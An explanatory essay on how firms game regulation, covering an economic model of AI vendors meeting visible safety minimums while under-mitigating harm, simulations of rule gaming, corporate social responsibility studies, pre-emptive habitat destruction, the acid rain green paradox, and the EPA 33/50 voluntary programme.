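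2. The deployer observes both and adopts the system if *v* reaches a minimum that a procurement rule or certificate requires. It then decides how closely to monitor the system (*m*).
3. The system may cause harm. If it does, and if evidence emerges, the regulator penalises the vendor.

The deployer knows how careful the vendor has been, but the regulator can act only on evidence. The vendor controls much of that evidence, so the regulator has difficulty proving how careful the vendor was.

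In the authors' worked example, the minimum for *v* is 0.2 and the chance of harm with no mitigation is 0.6. With most of the other parameters set to 1, the model becomes:

chance of harm = 0.6 − *e*

chance of evidence, *p* = 1 − exp(−*v* − *m*)

vendor's payoff = income from the sale − *v*²/2 − *e*²/2 − (0.6 − *e*) × (*p* + *Δ*)

deployer's payoff = net value of the system − *m*²/2 − (0.6 − *e*) × (1 − *p*/(1 + *s*))

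The term *Δ* is the additional exposure to penalties that independent audits create, and *s* is the cost of switching to another vendor. A deployer with evidence of harm can recover some of its losses, but it recovers less if the vendor knows the deployer can't easily leave. The lock-in created by high switching costs therefore makes monitoring less worthwhile.

Once the vendor reaches the minimum of 0.2, more visible safety brings no more sales. It costs money and makes evidence more likely, so the vendor stops there. The deployer would monitor a little less if the system were easier to check, but not by enough to cancel the extra evidence. The vendor would therefore stop at the minimum even if auditability were free.

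The vendor then chooses mitigation by comparing its cost with the penalties it avoids. If nobody monitored the system, evidence would emerge in about 18% of harmful cases, because 1 − exp(−0.2) is 0.18. The vendor would do 0.18 units of mitigation, while the best level for society is 0.6, which removes all the harm, because even the last increment of mitigation costs less than the harm it prevents. Burnat and Davidson call the vendor's choice proxy compliance.

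Monitoring by the deployer leads the vendor to do more mitigation for two reasons. It makes evidence more likely, and it gives the vendor an added incentive to make the system safer, because the deployer will then monitor it less closely.

The example is solved for three settings. Portability means the deployer can move to another vendor fairly cheaply. The evidence column excludes independent auditors' findings.

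| Setting | *s* | *Δ* | Monitoring | Chance of evidence | Mitigation | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lock-in, no audit | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Portability, no audit | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Portability and strong independent audit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0 |

Visible safety is 0.2 in every row, so a regulator that checked only whether the vendor met the minimum could not tell a system with expected harm of 0.37 from one with none.

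Portability cuts expected harm by about 27%, but lock-in isn't the main cause of the problem. Even if switching cost nothing, the same equations would give mitigation of about 0.39 and expected harm of 0.21. The vendor would still mitigate too little because evidence would be too rare.

In the last row, the audit alone eliminates the harm. A *Δ* of about 0.42 would be enough to do this, even with high lock-in. The vendor would also choose full mitigation if it were liable for 42% of any harm, whether or not evidence emerged through the usual channels. Mandatory incident reports can help too, if they reach the regulator in a form it can act on. Burnat and Davidson warn that an audit can itself become a matter of appearances, in which case it adds little to *Δ*.

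Raising the visible minimum would also increase mitigation in this model. If nobody monitors the system, raising the minimum from 0.2 to 0.5 increases mitigation from 0.18 to 0.39. This result depends on the assumption that greater auditability always produces more evidence. Requiring extra documents that could never support a penalty would increase the vendor's costs without changing mitigation.

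These figures are illustrative and not calibrated to any market. The paper presents the model as a source of predictions to test.

### When the firm grows

Burnat and Davidson hold scale fixed, so their vendor can't use its good standing to sell more systems. But 37% growth would be enough to undo the gain from portability:

1.37 × 0.272 ≈ 0.372

This assumes that mitigation per system stays the same as the vendor grows. That is reasonable if the vendor has to pay for safety with every sale, for example by sending staff to train each customer. But a software vendor can fix a fault once and send the fix to everyone. A larger vendor would then have a stronger reason to fix the fault, because it would face more penalties for it and pay no more to fix it. If mitigation is a single cost, 37% growth raises mitigation from 0.33 to about 0.40, and total harm stays at about 0.27.

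This works only if the regulator can pursue more cases as the vendor grows. If it has the staff for only a fixed number, each harm becomes less likely to lead to a penalty, and the vendor has less reason to make the fix.

The added risk from a more capable system is less likely to correct itself. Suppose the vendor replaces its system with a more powerful one, which raises the chance of harm before mitigation from 0.6 to 0.7. With portability and no audit, the vendor raises mitigation only from 0.33 to 0.36, and expected harm per system rises from 0.27 to 0.34. The vendor can truthfully say it is doing more safety work than before, even though its system has become more dangerous.

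### Clearer rules and the legal line

Regulators can try to make it harder for firms to look safe without being safer by writing more precise rules. Some governments are interested in writing rules as computer code, so that a firm can test whether it complies before it acts. A precise rule reduces accidental violations, but it also shows firms how much risk they can take without breaking it.

*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulates this trade-off. Each market has 80 firms, which choose among seven strategies, from doing more than the law requires to openly breaking it. Over 240 periods, they learn by trial and error and copy profitable rivals. The law sets a maximum risk score, and a firm counts as just inside the line if its score is at or slightly below that maximum.

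| | Ambiguous rules | Clear, machine-readable rules |
|---|---|---|
| Share of firms actually just inside the line | 0.367 | 0.411 |
| Share that appear to be there in the regulator's data | 0.281 | 0.403 |
| Share of firms breaking the rule | 0.223 | 0.271 |
| Index of harm to consumers | 0.175 | 0.202 |

The simulation is not based on data from any real industry. The costs and harms of each strategy were chosen to make the mechanism easy to inspect.

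Clearer rules changed what firms did and also improved the regulator's measurements. In the regulator's data, the share of firms just inside the line rose by 0.122, but the true increase was 0.044. An official who relied on the data would have overestimated the change in behaviour almost threefold.

Violations also rose, so firms that kept to the letter of the rule caused only part of the increase in harm. When He made only the regulator's measurements more precise, the share of firms just inside the line was 0.376, close to the figure under ambiguous rules, so precise measurement did not cause most of the crowding there. The rest of the effect depends on other changes that He assumed would come with clear rules, including faster adjustment, more imitation and a change in how much harm loopholes do. If real firms don't respond to clear rules in these ways, the case against precision is much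 weaker.

He also tried two remedies. In the first, the regulator adjusted its limit and audit rate in response to harm and crowding. Harm fell from 0.202 to 0.194, but about as many firms stayed near the limit. The second kept the expected number of audits the same, made them less predictable and added a check on harmful outcomes. Harm fell to 0.177, mostly because of the outcome check; without it, harm was 0.197. The check helped even though its measure of harm was noisy and partly delayed, because firms couldn't pass it just by staying below the legal limit.

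### Good works and reputation

Firms also do visible good works to improve their reputations. *Individual and Corporate Social Responsibility* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2010) attributes good deeds to a mix of altruism, material incentives and concern for one's image. People who care about their image have a reason to choose good deeds that others will notice.

In one of the paper's examples, an Italian scheme awarded medals to frequent blood donors, but the awards had a significant effect only when newspapers published the results. Donors also tended to give just enough to qualify for a medal, much as Burnat and Davidson's vendor stops at the minimum. In another, more altruistic volunteer firefighters in Vermont spent more time in training, which few people see, but did not answer more emergency calls. Volunteers with special firefighting licence plates showed the opposite pattern.

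The desire to look responsible can direct money to visible measures instead of more effective ones. A household gains more prestige from a hybrid car or solar panels than from insulation or an efficient furnace, although Bénabou and Tirole write that the less visible investments do more for the environment. A company may similarly prefer funding a public safety institute to installing better valves.

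People may also avoid learning about harm. In one experiment the paper describes, about three-quarters of participants gave up a little money to treat another person fairly when they knew how their choice would affect that person. When they could find out for free but didn't have to, half chose not to know and took the more profitable option. A firm has another reason not to find out, because an internal test that finds a hazard may later become evidence against it.

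Bénabou and Tirole discuss moral licensing, in which people who have recently done something good feel freer to behave badly. The studies of this effect observed individuals, and a company is subject to other pressures, such as competitors and shareholders. But managers and engineers make a company's safety decisions, and good works might change how they behave.

In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Momeni looked for this effect in a field experiment with more than 1,500 workers. They hired people for a job and told some of them about the firm's charitable giving. The number of workers who shirked their main duties was 24% higher when the firm introduced its charitable giving. They consider the pattern consistent with moral licensing.

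A similar experiment found the opposite. Burbano and Chiles (2018), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*, hired online workers to make market research calls and leave voicemails. The researchers secretly owned the phone numbers, so they could compare the calls workers reported with the calls they made. Workers who learned of the employer's social responsibility misreported 0.65 fewer calls out of five. A pledge to be honest reduced misreporting by 0.54 calls. Neither treatment changed how often workers claimed bonuses they hadn't earned.

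How the firm describes its donation may explain the difference. According to Burbano and Chiles, an earlier version of List and Momeni's study found a significant effect only when the firm said it was donating "on behalf of all workers who help us with this project", which gives workers some credit for the gift. Workers may therefore feel licensed to misbehave when they see the good deed as their own, but more obliged to behave well when they credit their employer.

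Neither experiment gives much reason to think that a safety pledge makes a chemical company more careless. Both involved temporary workers, and the misconduct hurt the employer. A company's engineers might react differently to a promise about their own work. The experiments suggest that regulators shouldn't treat unrelated good works as evidence of safety, since these could improve or worsen behaviour.

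### When appearances are informative

A regulator can still learn something from a firm's visible efforts if those efforts cost a careless firm more than a careful one. Suppose two firms could each have an accident that would cause $200 million of harm. The chance of an accident each year is 1% for the careful firm and 4% for the careless one. The regulator can't tell them apart, and its trust would be worth $5 million a year to either firm in faster approvals and fewer inspections.

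Publishing a safety report costs the careful firm and the careless firm $1 million each, so both publish and the regulator can't tell them apart. Now suppose a firm can earn trust only by promising to pay in full for any accident. The promise has an expected cost of $2 million for the careful firm and $8 million for the careless one. Only the careful firm makes it, so the regulator can tell which firm is careful.

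More generally, a signal separates the two firms when:

cost to the careful firm < value of the regulator's trust < cost to the careless firm

A stronger regulatory threat can stop the promise from identifying the careful firm. If officials become more suspicious and their trust is now worth $10 million, the careless firm will make the promise too. The promise still gives both firms a reason to prevent accidents. A safety report that both firms publish doesn't identify the careful firm or give either firm a reason to prevent accidents.

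Social pressure can also weaken a signal. Bénabou and Tirole argue that as more people join a good cause, joining brings less honour and staying out brings more stigma. A firm might therefore publish a safety report because not publishing one would look alarming, even if nobody learns much from reading it.

The promise to pay works only if the firm has enough money to keep it. A company with assets of $50 million can't pay for $200 million of harm, so its promise has an expected cost of at most $0.5 million if it is careful and $2 million if it is careless. Either way, the company would make the promise to gain trust worth $5 million. The promise is therefore least informative when an accident could cost far more than the company is worth.

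Burnat and Davidson leave signalling out of their model by assuming that everyone knows the system's underlying risk. They note that if only the vendor knew the risk, its visible choices about safety and mitigation might reveal it, or vendors with different risks might all make the same choices.

Even an informative signal is evidence only about the firm at the time it sent the signal. A company that earns the regulator's trust by passing a demanding inspection in January can cut its maintenance budget in February. A promise to pay for accidents is harder to exploit in this way because it still applies when an accident happens.

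## When does an expected crackdown make firms take more risk now?

Reassuring a regulator is worthwhile only if the firm thinks it can still influence what the regulator does. A firm that expects a ban however careful it is may hurry to finish the risky activity before the ban starts. It may also try to grow until a ban would anger too many voters, avoid looking for hazards it would have to disclose, or gamble because it could never pay for the worst outcome.

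### Acting before the ban

Suppose a firm can launch a product now and earn 100. Alternatively, it can spend a year on safety work and earn 120 from a better version, unless the government bans the product in the meantime. If the chance of a ban is *p*, then:

value of waiting = 120 × (1 − *p*)

Waiting is worth more than 100 only if the chance of a ban is below one in six.

| What the firm expects | Chance of a ban if it waits | Value of waiting | Value of going ahead | Choice |
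|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0% | 120 | 100 | Wait |
| A 30% chance whatever it does | 30% | 84 | 100 | Go ahead |
| Its own restraint cuts the chance from 30% to 10% | 10% | 108 | 100 | Wait |

Without the threat of a ban, the firm would have done the safety work. A 30% chance of a ban leads it to launch the more dangerous version, unless its own restraint would make a ban much less likely. If restraint cut the chance only to 20%, waiting would be worth 96 and the firm would still launch that version.

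Now suppose ten firms face the same choice, and each one that waits lowers the chance of a ban by two percentage points. If a firm expects no others to wait, waiting would leave it with a 28% chance of a ban and be worth about 86, so it goes ahead. If all ten wait, the chance falls to 10% and waiting is worth 108 to each firm. A firm will wait if it expects at least six others to wait.

A firm that launches early has already earned its 100, so a later ban makes no difference to it. In the free-riding that weakens pre-emption through restraint, by contrast, a firm that does nothing still benefits from its rivals' efforts. Small firms can all hold back if a trade body convinces them that most of the others will wait. Without that confidence, each firm launches early. Waiting would be even less attractive if a rival might capture the market first, as in a race among AI developers.

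### Landowners and the woodpecker

The US Endangered Species Act gives some landowners a similar choice. Owners can't legally damage the habitat of an endangered species that lives on their land, but before the species arrives, they can legally cut down the trees that would attract it.

Lueck and Michael (2003) studied this behaviour in North Carolina in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*. The red-cockaded woodpecker prefers to nest in pines more than 70 years old and may travel up to 15 miles to find a new home. Guidelines issued in 1985 required an owner to protect 60 to 300 acres for each colony. Leaving 200 acres of mature pine standing could cost $30,000 to $200,000 in lost timber sales. A 1996 guide from the National Association of Home Builders described keeping land unsuitable for protected species as the "scorched earth" technique.

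In their model, the owner cuts early if:

*γ* × *δ* × (*B* − *A*) > *C*

Here *γ* is the chance that the birds arrive, and *δ* is the chance that officials find them. *B* is the value of the timber, *A* is what the owner could still earn under the restrictions, for example from quail hunting, and *C* is the cost of cutting too soon. If *B* is 120, *A* is 0 and *C* is 20, the owner cuts when the chance of restrictions is above one in six, as in the earlier example. Better detection raises *δ*, which makes owners more likely to destroy habitat before the birds arrive.

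Lueck and Michael tested this on 1,199 privately owned forest plots, which government surveyors had visited in 1984–85 and again in 1989–90. Owners had cut 32% of the plots between the two visits. The researchers counted the woodpecker colonies near each plot and allowed for the value of the timber, the age and species of the trees, the quality of the site and the type of owner. They estimated these chances that an owner would cut a plot:

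| Age of the trees | No colonies within 15 miles | 7 colonies | 171 colonies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 27.8% | 28.0% | 33.8% |
| 50 years | 44.1% | 44.3% | 50.9% |
| 70 years | 61.5% | 61.7% | 67.8% |

A few nearby colonies made almost no difference, but a large population raised the chance by about six or seven percentage points. Going from 7 colonies to 171 also lowered the average age at which owners cut their trees by 3.3 years. Lueck and Michael think a small number of owners probably made large changes. If 10% of owners had cut at 40 years instead of 70, the average would have fallen by three years.

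However, the areas with the most woodpecker colonies were in five counties of the Sandhills region, where owners may have had other reasons to cut. The number of colonies within five miles also had no statistically significant effect, although the nearest birds should pose the greatest threat. Lueck and Michael suggest that restrictions may already have stopped some of the nearest owners from cutting.

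Later evidence makes the regulatory explanation more plausible. In 1992 the government drafted guidelines that roughly halved the acreage an owner had to protect, and in 1995 it began offering owners protection from future restrictions. A follow-up by Lueck and Michael (2004) found little pre-emptive cutting in the 1990s. If Sandhills owners had been quicker to cut for other reasons, the pattern would probably have continued. A separate study, *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting* (Zhang 2004), also found that owners near known or suspected woodpecker habitat were more likely to cut.

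The owner's incentives matter too. *Preemptive Habitat Destruction and the Endangered Species Act* (Michael 1998) found that, among private owners, only industrial ones responded to the threat. The 2004 study found that the Act reduced logging in national forests in the Pacific Northwest, where managers work for the government and don't lose personally when restrictions make the timber worthless.

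Lueck and Michael's study shows that the threat of regulation made some owners destroy habitat, but not that the Act harmed the woodpecker overall. They estimated that owners in southeastern North Carolina cut an extra 5,090 to 15,144 acres, which might have housed 25 to 76 colonies. The Act also protected trees where woodpeckers already lived, and the researchers couldn't tell how many of those the owners would otherwise have cut.

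### Coal before the acid rain limits

In November 1990, President George H. W. Bush signed a law to limit sulphur dioxide, a cause of acid rain. The limits took effect in January 1995 for 263 of the dirtiest generating units at power plants, so coal companies and plant owners had four years to act before then.

A theory known as the green paradox predicts that pollution will rise before limits on it take effect. Coal owners expect weaker demand once the limits begin, so they sell more beforehand, which lowers the price and leads power plants to burn more. Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2012), in *Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?*, tested this with monthly records of coal deliveries from 1986 to 1994. They compared coal use at plants that faced the 1995 limits with coal use at other coal plants, mainly in the same states.

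| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| Coal becomes cheaper | The price of coal bought for immediate delivery, on the spot market, fell by about 9%. The discount for high-sulphur coal grew by about 40%. |
| Affected plants use more coal | They didn't overall. Those that bought more than 40% of their coal on the spot market did. |
| Affected plants use dirtier coal | Their spot purchases became cleaner from 1991, by roughly 5–7% relative to the other plants. |

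The price result is the weakest causal evidence of the three, because it compares prices before and after the announcement without a comparison group that the law didn't affect. The coal use results are more convincing, because the affected and comparison plants had followed similar trends before the law.

Di Maria and his co-authors found no substantive evidence that the announcement raised emissions. They give several reasons why power plants made little use of the cheaper coal. Many were already running near full capacity, and four years was too short to justify expanding an old plant. Most bought their coal under long-term contracts. Some also had to submit their plans for meeting the new limits for state approval, and these plants moved to cleaner coal faster than the other affected plants.

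A firm that wants to act before a rule takes effect can therefore rush only if it has spare capacity or a willing buyer. *Going Full Circle* (Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf, 2013) shows mathematically that extraction increases less after an announcement when demand responds less to price. A landowner can sell a stand of pine all at once, but a power plant that already runs day and night can't burn much more coal.

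Draining a wetland is also quick. In 1999, after North Carolina proposed stricter drainage rules, landowners developed 15 to 20 times as much wetland in a few months as they normally did in a year, according to a newspaper report that Lueck and Michael cite.

### Growing too big to ban

Some firms respond to a likely ban by getting bigger. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) gives that name to lines of business in which changing the law is a significant part of the plan. One tactic it describes is to operate in a legal grey area and grow "too big to ban" before officials can respond.

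Their best-known example is Uber, whose app connects passengers with drivers in cities that tightly regulate taxis. In 2015 New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed a cap on the growth of such services. Uber added a "de Blasio" button to its app, which showed users a 25-minute wait and directed them to a petition (Barry and Pollman 2016, an earlier draft of the article). City hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days, and the city dropped the plan, at least for a time.

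Growth can raise a company's expected earnings by making a ban less likely. Suppose a company that is already operating will earn 120 next year unless the government bans it. If it stays small, the chance of a ban is 30%, so it expects to earn 84. If it spends 15 on discounts to attract users who would protest a ban, the chance falls to 10% and it expects to earn 108 − 15 = 93. The company would choose to grow even if the new users brought in no extra profit.

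This company is pivotal, but it lowers the chance of a ban by expanding, because the users it gains add to total risk and also make it harder for officials to respond. A pivotal firm has a reason to restrain itself only if restraint does more than growth to prevent a crackdown.

The strategy doesn't always harm the public. Taxi rules protected existing owners from competition by limiting the number of cabs, and passengers may have gained when Uber got around those rules. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) argues that this kind of lawbreaking offers overlooked opportunities for democratic feedback. But a company's popularity reflects what its users gain, and they may not be the people at risk.

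The strategy also doesn't always succeed. Uber lost some of its battles, and a group called ResponsibleOhio spent more than $20 million on a failed campaign to legalise marijuana and give its backers the exclusive right to grow it for recreational use. Barry and Pollman mostly describe prominent companies, so we can't tell from their cases how often the strategy works. It probably works better for a popular app than for a chemical plant, whose neighbours bear the risk and may never buy its products.

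### Not looking for hazards

A firm that discovers a hazard can fix it, but if it must also report the discovery, it may prefer not to look. Steven Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992) examines whether the law gives people enough reason to learn how dangerous their activities are.

Suppose a firm's product has a 20% chance of containing a serious fault. The fault would cause expected harm of 50, and the firm would have to pay for all of it. A test that always finds the fault costs 1, and fixing the fault costs 10. Without the test, the firm expects to pay 0.2 × 50 = 10.

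If the firm can fix the fault without telling anyone, testing costs it an average of 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3, so it tests. Now suppose it has to report the fault, and the report brings a 30% chance that the regulator bans a product worth 120. That adds 36 to the cost of finding the fault:

cost of testing = 1 + 0.2 × (10 + 36) = 10.2

The firm is now slightly better off not knowing, so it skips a test that would have saved 7 on average, even though it would have to pay for all the harm. If it paid for only 20% of the harm, not knowing would cost it 2, and it would skip the test even without a duty to report.

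The example assumes that an accident wouldn't bring a ban. If accidents were likely to expose the fault and lead to a crackdown anyway, firms would have less reason to avoid testing. The duty to report is therefore most likely to discourage testing for hazards that take years to cause harm or leave no clear evidence of who caused it.

Insurance can create a similar problem, because an insurer may classify the firm as high-risk after a test and charge it more. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2015), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, conclude that this may make information about risk harmful to society on balance, even though the information helps reduce accidents.

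Strategic ignorance is hard to measure, since a firm that never ran a test has no result to hide. The experiment that Bénabou and Tirole describe shows that some people avoid learning about harm, but it doesn't show how often companies do. A regulator can reduce the problem by requiring firms to run the tests, or by rewarding firms that report their own faults.

### Gambling when the firm can't pay

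A firm that can't pay for the harm it might cause has less reason to prevent that harm. Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2008) covers this, which is called the judgment-proof problem. An expected crackdown can make the problem worse, because a firm with a doubtful future has less to lose.

Suppose a firm is worth 200, nearly all of it in future profits. A cautious plan would earn 10 this year. A risky plan would earn 20 in 95% of cases, but in the other 5% it would cause an accident that did 500 of harm and bankrupted the firm. The risky plan is worth:

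- 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 500 = −6 if the firm had to pay for all the harm
- 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 200 = 9 if it can lose only what it is worth
- 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 140 = 12 if there is also a 30% chance that a later ban will wipe out its future profits

The firm is cautious when its future is secure, since 10 is more than 9. A 30% chance of a ban lowers its expected future profits to 140, which makes the risky plan the better choice. Any chance of a ban above 10% has this effect. If caution itself cut the chance of a ban from 30% to 10%, it would add 40 to the firm's expected future profits, and the firm would choose the cautious plan.

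The usual remedies make sure that the firm can pay. Shavell examined two of them, minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance, in a 2005 article. A firm with assets of 500 would reject the risky plan. Insurance would help only if the insurer, unlike the regulator, could see which plan the firm had chosen and set the premium to match.

### Hiding how cheap safety is

A firm may also do less than it could to reduce risk because it doesn't want to reveal how little it would cost to be safer. If it does well this year, the regulator may make that performance next year's minimum. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

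Suppose a firm can halve its emissions for 8 a year, but the regulator thinks it would cost 30 and doesn't require it. If the firm makes the cut voluntarily, it earns goodwill worth 12 in the first year. The regulator then learns the true cost and requires the cut in the second year, when it earns the firm no more goodwill. Over the two years the firm would pay 16 to gain 12, so it doesn't make the cut and lets the regulator keep believing the cost is 30.

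Most models in which firms' restraint prevents a law assume that everyone knows what abatement costs, so a firm reveals nothing by abating. If the public or the regulator doesn't know the cost, voluntary abatement can increase demand for a stricter law by showing that firms could easily comply.

The problem is smaller when the regulator can already observe the cost, for instance because firms buy the same filter from the same supplier. It is also smaller for a firm that sells the safety technology, since a stricter rule would bring it customers.

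### Exemptions and retroactive rules

New rules often exempt existing activity, a practice known as grandfathering. A retroactive rule instead applies to what firms did before it passed. In the example of the firm that can launch now or wait, the choice depends heavily on how a ban would treat products already on the market. Suppose again that the chance of a ban is 30% whatever the firm does:

| Treatment of existing products | Value of going ahead | Value of waiting |
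|---|---|---|
| The firm keeps what it has earned | 100 | 84 |
| It may also keep selling, and gains 40 because the ban keeps rivals out | 112 | 84 |
| It has to give up half its earnings | 85 | 84 |
| It has to give up all its earnings | 70 | 84 |

The exemption that keeps rivals out can also lead a pivotal firm to go ahead instead of waiting. The firm expects 108 if it waits but, with the exemption, 112 if it goes ahead, partly because going ahead makes the ban more likely. A retroactive rule removes the reason to rush if it takes back a little more than half of what the firm earned. But the firm has to believe that the government will take the money back, and fear of this could also discourage investments that the public would want.

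Exemptions can also prolong existing risks. Di Maria and his co-authors note that US air pollution rules from the 1970s set stricter standards for new power plants than for old ones, so owners kept old boilers running longer and sulphur dioxide fell more slowly than policymakers had hoped. The acid rain programme avoided a related mistake by basing the affected plants' pollution allowances on the fuel they had used in 1985–87, so burning extra coal after the announcement didn't earn a plant a larger allowance.

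An exemption can instead reward owners who wait. Under the Safe Harbor programme, which began in 1995, officials count the woodpeckers on a property when the owner joins. The owner has to maintain that number but can remove habitat used by any additional birds after giving 60 days' notice, as News From The States explains. Owners have less reason to cut early because attracting more birds doesn't lead to a stricter requirement, but the additional habitat has no lasting protection.

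An exemption for existing operators is close to the best possible outcome for a company trying to grow too big to ban. The threat of a retroactive ban would do little to deter such a company, because officials would have to take the service away from users who would protest. A temporary limit on growth, imposed while the company is still small, would be easier to enforce.

An exemption for hazards that a firm didn't know about rewards it for not looking. The firm has a reason to test if it is liable for any hazard that reasonable testing would have found, even when the liability comes from a rule passed later.

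Retroactive penalties do little to deter a firm that couldn't pay them. An exemption may even make such a firm more careful, because it protects the future profits the firm would lose in an accident. In the gambling example, a firm that knew a ban wouldn't apply to it would again have 200 to lose and would choose the cautious plan. This works only if the firm would still lose its exemption after an accident.

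## Did voluntary programmes reduce pollution?

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals, including benzene, lead and mercury, by more than the law required. Its 33/50 programme aimed to cut these releases from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. The EPA began with the 509 largest polluters and eventually invited 10,167 firms, of which 1,294 joined.

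Each participant had to file a plan, and more than 82% set a specific target. EPA couldn't enforce these targets, and Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation* noted that firms were "free to renege". No outside auditor checked their progress, but plants already had to report their releases to a federal database, the Toxics Release Inventory, so EPA could at least see whether the reported figures fell.

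They fell a long way. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, give EPA's figures for 1990 to 1996:

| Releases | Change |
|---|---|
| The 17 chemicals, all reporting firms | −52% |
| The same, without two chemicals that deplete the ozone layer | −45% |
| Other chemicals in the inventory | −25% |
| The 17 chemicals, participants | −59% |
| The 17 chemicals, non-participants | −43% |

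The Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, already required firms to phase out the two ozone-depleting chemicals, so cuts in those can't be attributed to the programme. About 70% of the releases went into the air, and the Clean Air Act required EPA to set strict technology standards for hazardous air pollutants. Firms that expected these standards had a reason to cut early whether or not they joined the programme.

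Because EPA measured cuts from 1988, a firm could also join to get credit for those it had already made. This doesn't seem to have been usual. In Innes and Sam's sample, participants had cut their releases by 18.5% between 1988 and 1990, compared with 35.5% for non-participants.

### How much of the fall the programme caused

Participants cut their releases by about 16 percentage points more than non-participants, but economists who tried to correct for the selection problem have reached very different estimates of the programme's effect.

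Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied firms in the US chemical industry and allowed for differences between those that joined and those that didn't. They found that the programme reduced releases, by just under 19% according to Innes and Sam. The main objection is that Khanna and Damon didn't allow for changes over time that affected every firm.

Suppose that participants' releases fall from 100 to 60 after a programme starts, and that non-participants' releases fall from 100 to 65 over the same years. Because participation begins at the same time as the general decline, ignoring that decline can make the programme appear responsible for much of the participants' 40-point fall. Subtracting the non-participants' 35-point fall leaves a difference of 5 points.

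Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, studied invited firms from 19 groups of manufacturing industries. The programme attracted some of the heaviest polluters, but they concluded that emissions fell between 1991 and 1995 because of an independent trend, not the programme. They studied more industries than Khanna and Damon did, so both results could be right if the programme worked better in chemicals than elsewhere.

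Firm-level data may also have hidden an effect, because a company could enrol while some of its plants did nothing. *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (2012) found that participants reduced releases significantly faster than non-participants, and that the effect looked weaker when the researchers recorded participation by firm. However, Vidovic and Khanna (2011) re-examined the question using facility-level data, and Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, still count the pair's work among the studies that found no benefit.

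They also put *Did the EPA's voluntary industrial toxics program reduce emissions?* (Gamper-Rabindran, 2006) in this group. Gamper-Rabindran examined whether firms had moved waste elsewhere. The EPA wanted firms to produce less toxic waste, but a firm could also lower its reported releases by sending more waste to recyclers. The release figures might therefore overstate the public's gain, depending on what the recyclers did with the waste.

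Innes and Sam's own estimate is the largest. They followed 319 manufacturing firms from 1989 to 1995, allowed for changes that affected every firm in a given year, and corrected for selection. They concluded that by 1995 the programme had cut participants' releases by more than 45% of their 1990 level.

That 45-point figure is hard to reconcile with the simpler comparison in the same paper. Between 1991 and 1995, the average participant cut its releases by 50% and the average non-participant by 34%. If the programme caused a 45-point cut, participants would have cut their releases by only about 5% without it, far less than non-participants did.

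The way the authors measured releases may explain part of the puzzle. They used weight, adjusted for toxicity, and the average participant released nearly eight times as much as the average non-participant in 1990. If every firm had cut its releases by 30%, participants would have cut about 0.27 million pounds each and non-participants about 0.03 million. In an analysis by weight, some of that difference could look like an effect of the programme, although the authors' other controls may have removed part of it.

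The timing is also suspicious, because between 70% and 85% of the estimated effect came in 1992, the first full year of the programme. A firm can switch to another solvent in a few months, but it can rarely design and install new equipment that fast, so some participants had probably started making changes before they joined.

The programme may have led some firms to cut pollution sooner, but the evidence doesn't support an effect close to 45%. Resources (2007) reviewed case studies of 33/50 and other voluntary programmes and found no truly convincing evidence of dramatic improvements. It argued against relying on such programmes where the public wants major changes.

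### Fewer inspections for participants

EPA said participants would get no relief from normal enforcement. Innes and Sam doubted this and checked how often federal and state officials inspected 1,257 facilities or took action against them under the Clean Air Act.

| Chance in a given year | 1989–91 | 1992–95 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection, participants | 32.3% | 30.2% |
| Inspection, non-participants | 25.4% | 28.2% |
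| Enforcement action, participants | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Enforcement action, non-participants | 6.1% | 10.6% |

Participation had reduced the number of inspections by an estimated 37% by 1995, after adjusting for firm size, past violations and other differences. A second model, based only on whether a facility was inspected at all in a given year, gave a reduction of 26%. Enforcement actions became 44% less likely.

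These results depend heavily on the adjustments. The unadjusted figures suggest no leniency, since the average number of inspections per facility rose by about the same small amount for participants and non-participants. Innes and Sam explain that inspectors paid more attention to large firms in the mid-1990s and that participants were much larger than non-participants, so Innes and Sam would have expected inspections of participants to rise faster without the programme.

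An enforcement action in 1989 or 1990 raised a firm's chance of joining by about 12 percentage points. Such a firm had more to gain from friendlier inspectors, even if EPA had never promised them.

If officials did go easier on participants, this could have given firms a reason to cut releases, provided that the leniency depended on those cuts. But Innes and Sam estimate that the fall in releases accounted for only about 6% of the reduction in inspections, and that the rest came with membership. A firm that joined and did nothing might therefore have received most of the benefit, unless officials could tell it apart from firms that had cut their releases.

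There is no sign that participants took advantage of the fall in inspections by 1995, at least with the 17 chemicals. Most of the estimated cut in pollution came in 1992, before most of the fall in inspections, and it lasted. But Clean Air Act inspectors also check for other pollutants, and Innes and Sam didn't test whether participants became more careless with those.

### An industry code with no outside checks

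The chemical industry wrote its own code, Responsible Care, in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and another of the company's plants, in West Virginia, also had a leak. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% over the 1980s, and companies expected stricter regulation. The industry's main trade body, now the American Chemistry Council, made the code a condition of membership.

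King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the code bound firms only loosely. It listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Each firm chose its own goals, assessed its own progress and sent the result to the association with its chief executive's signature. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

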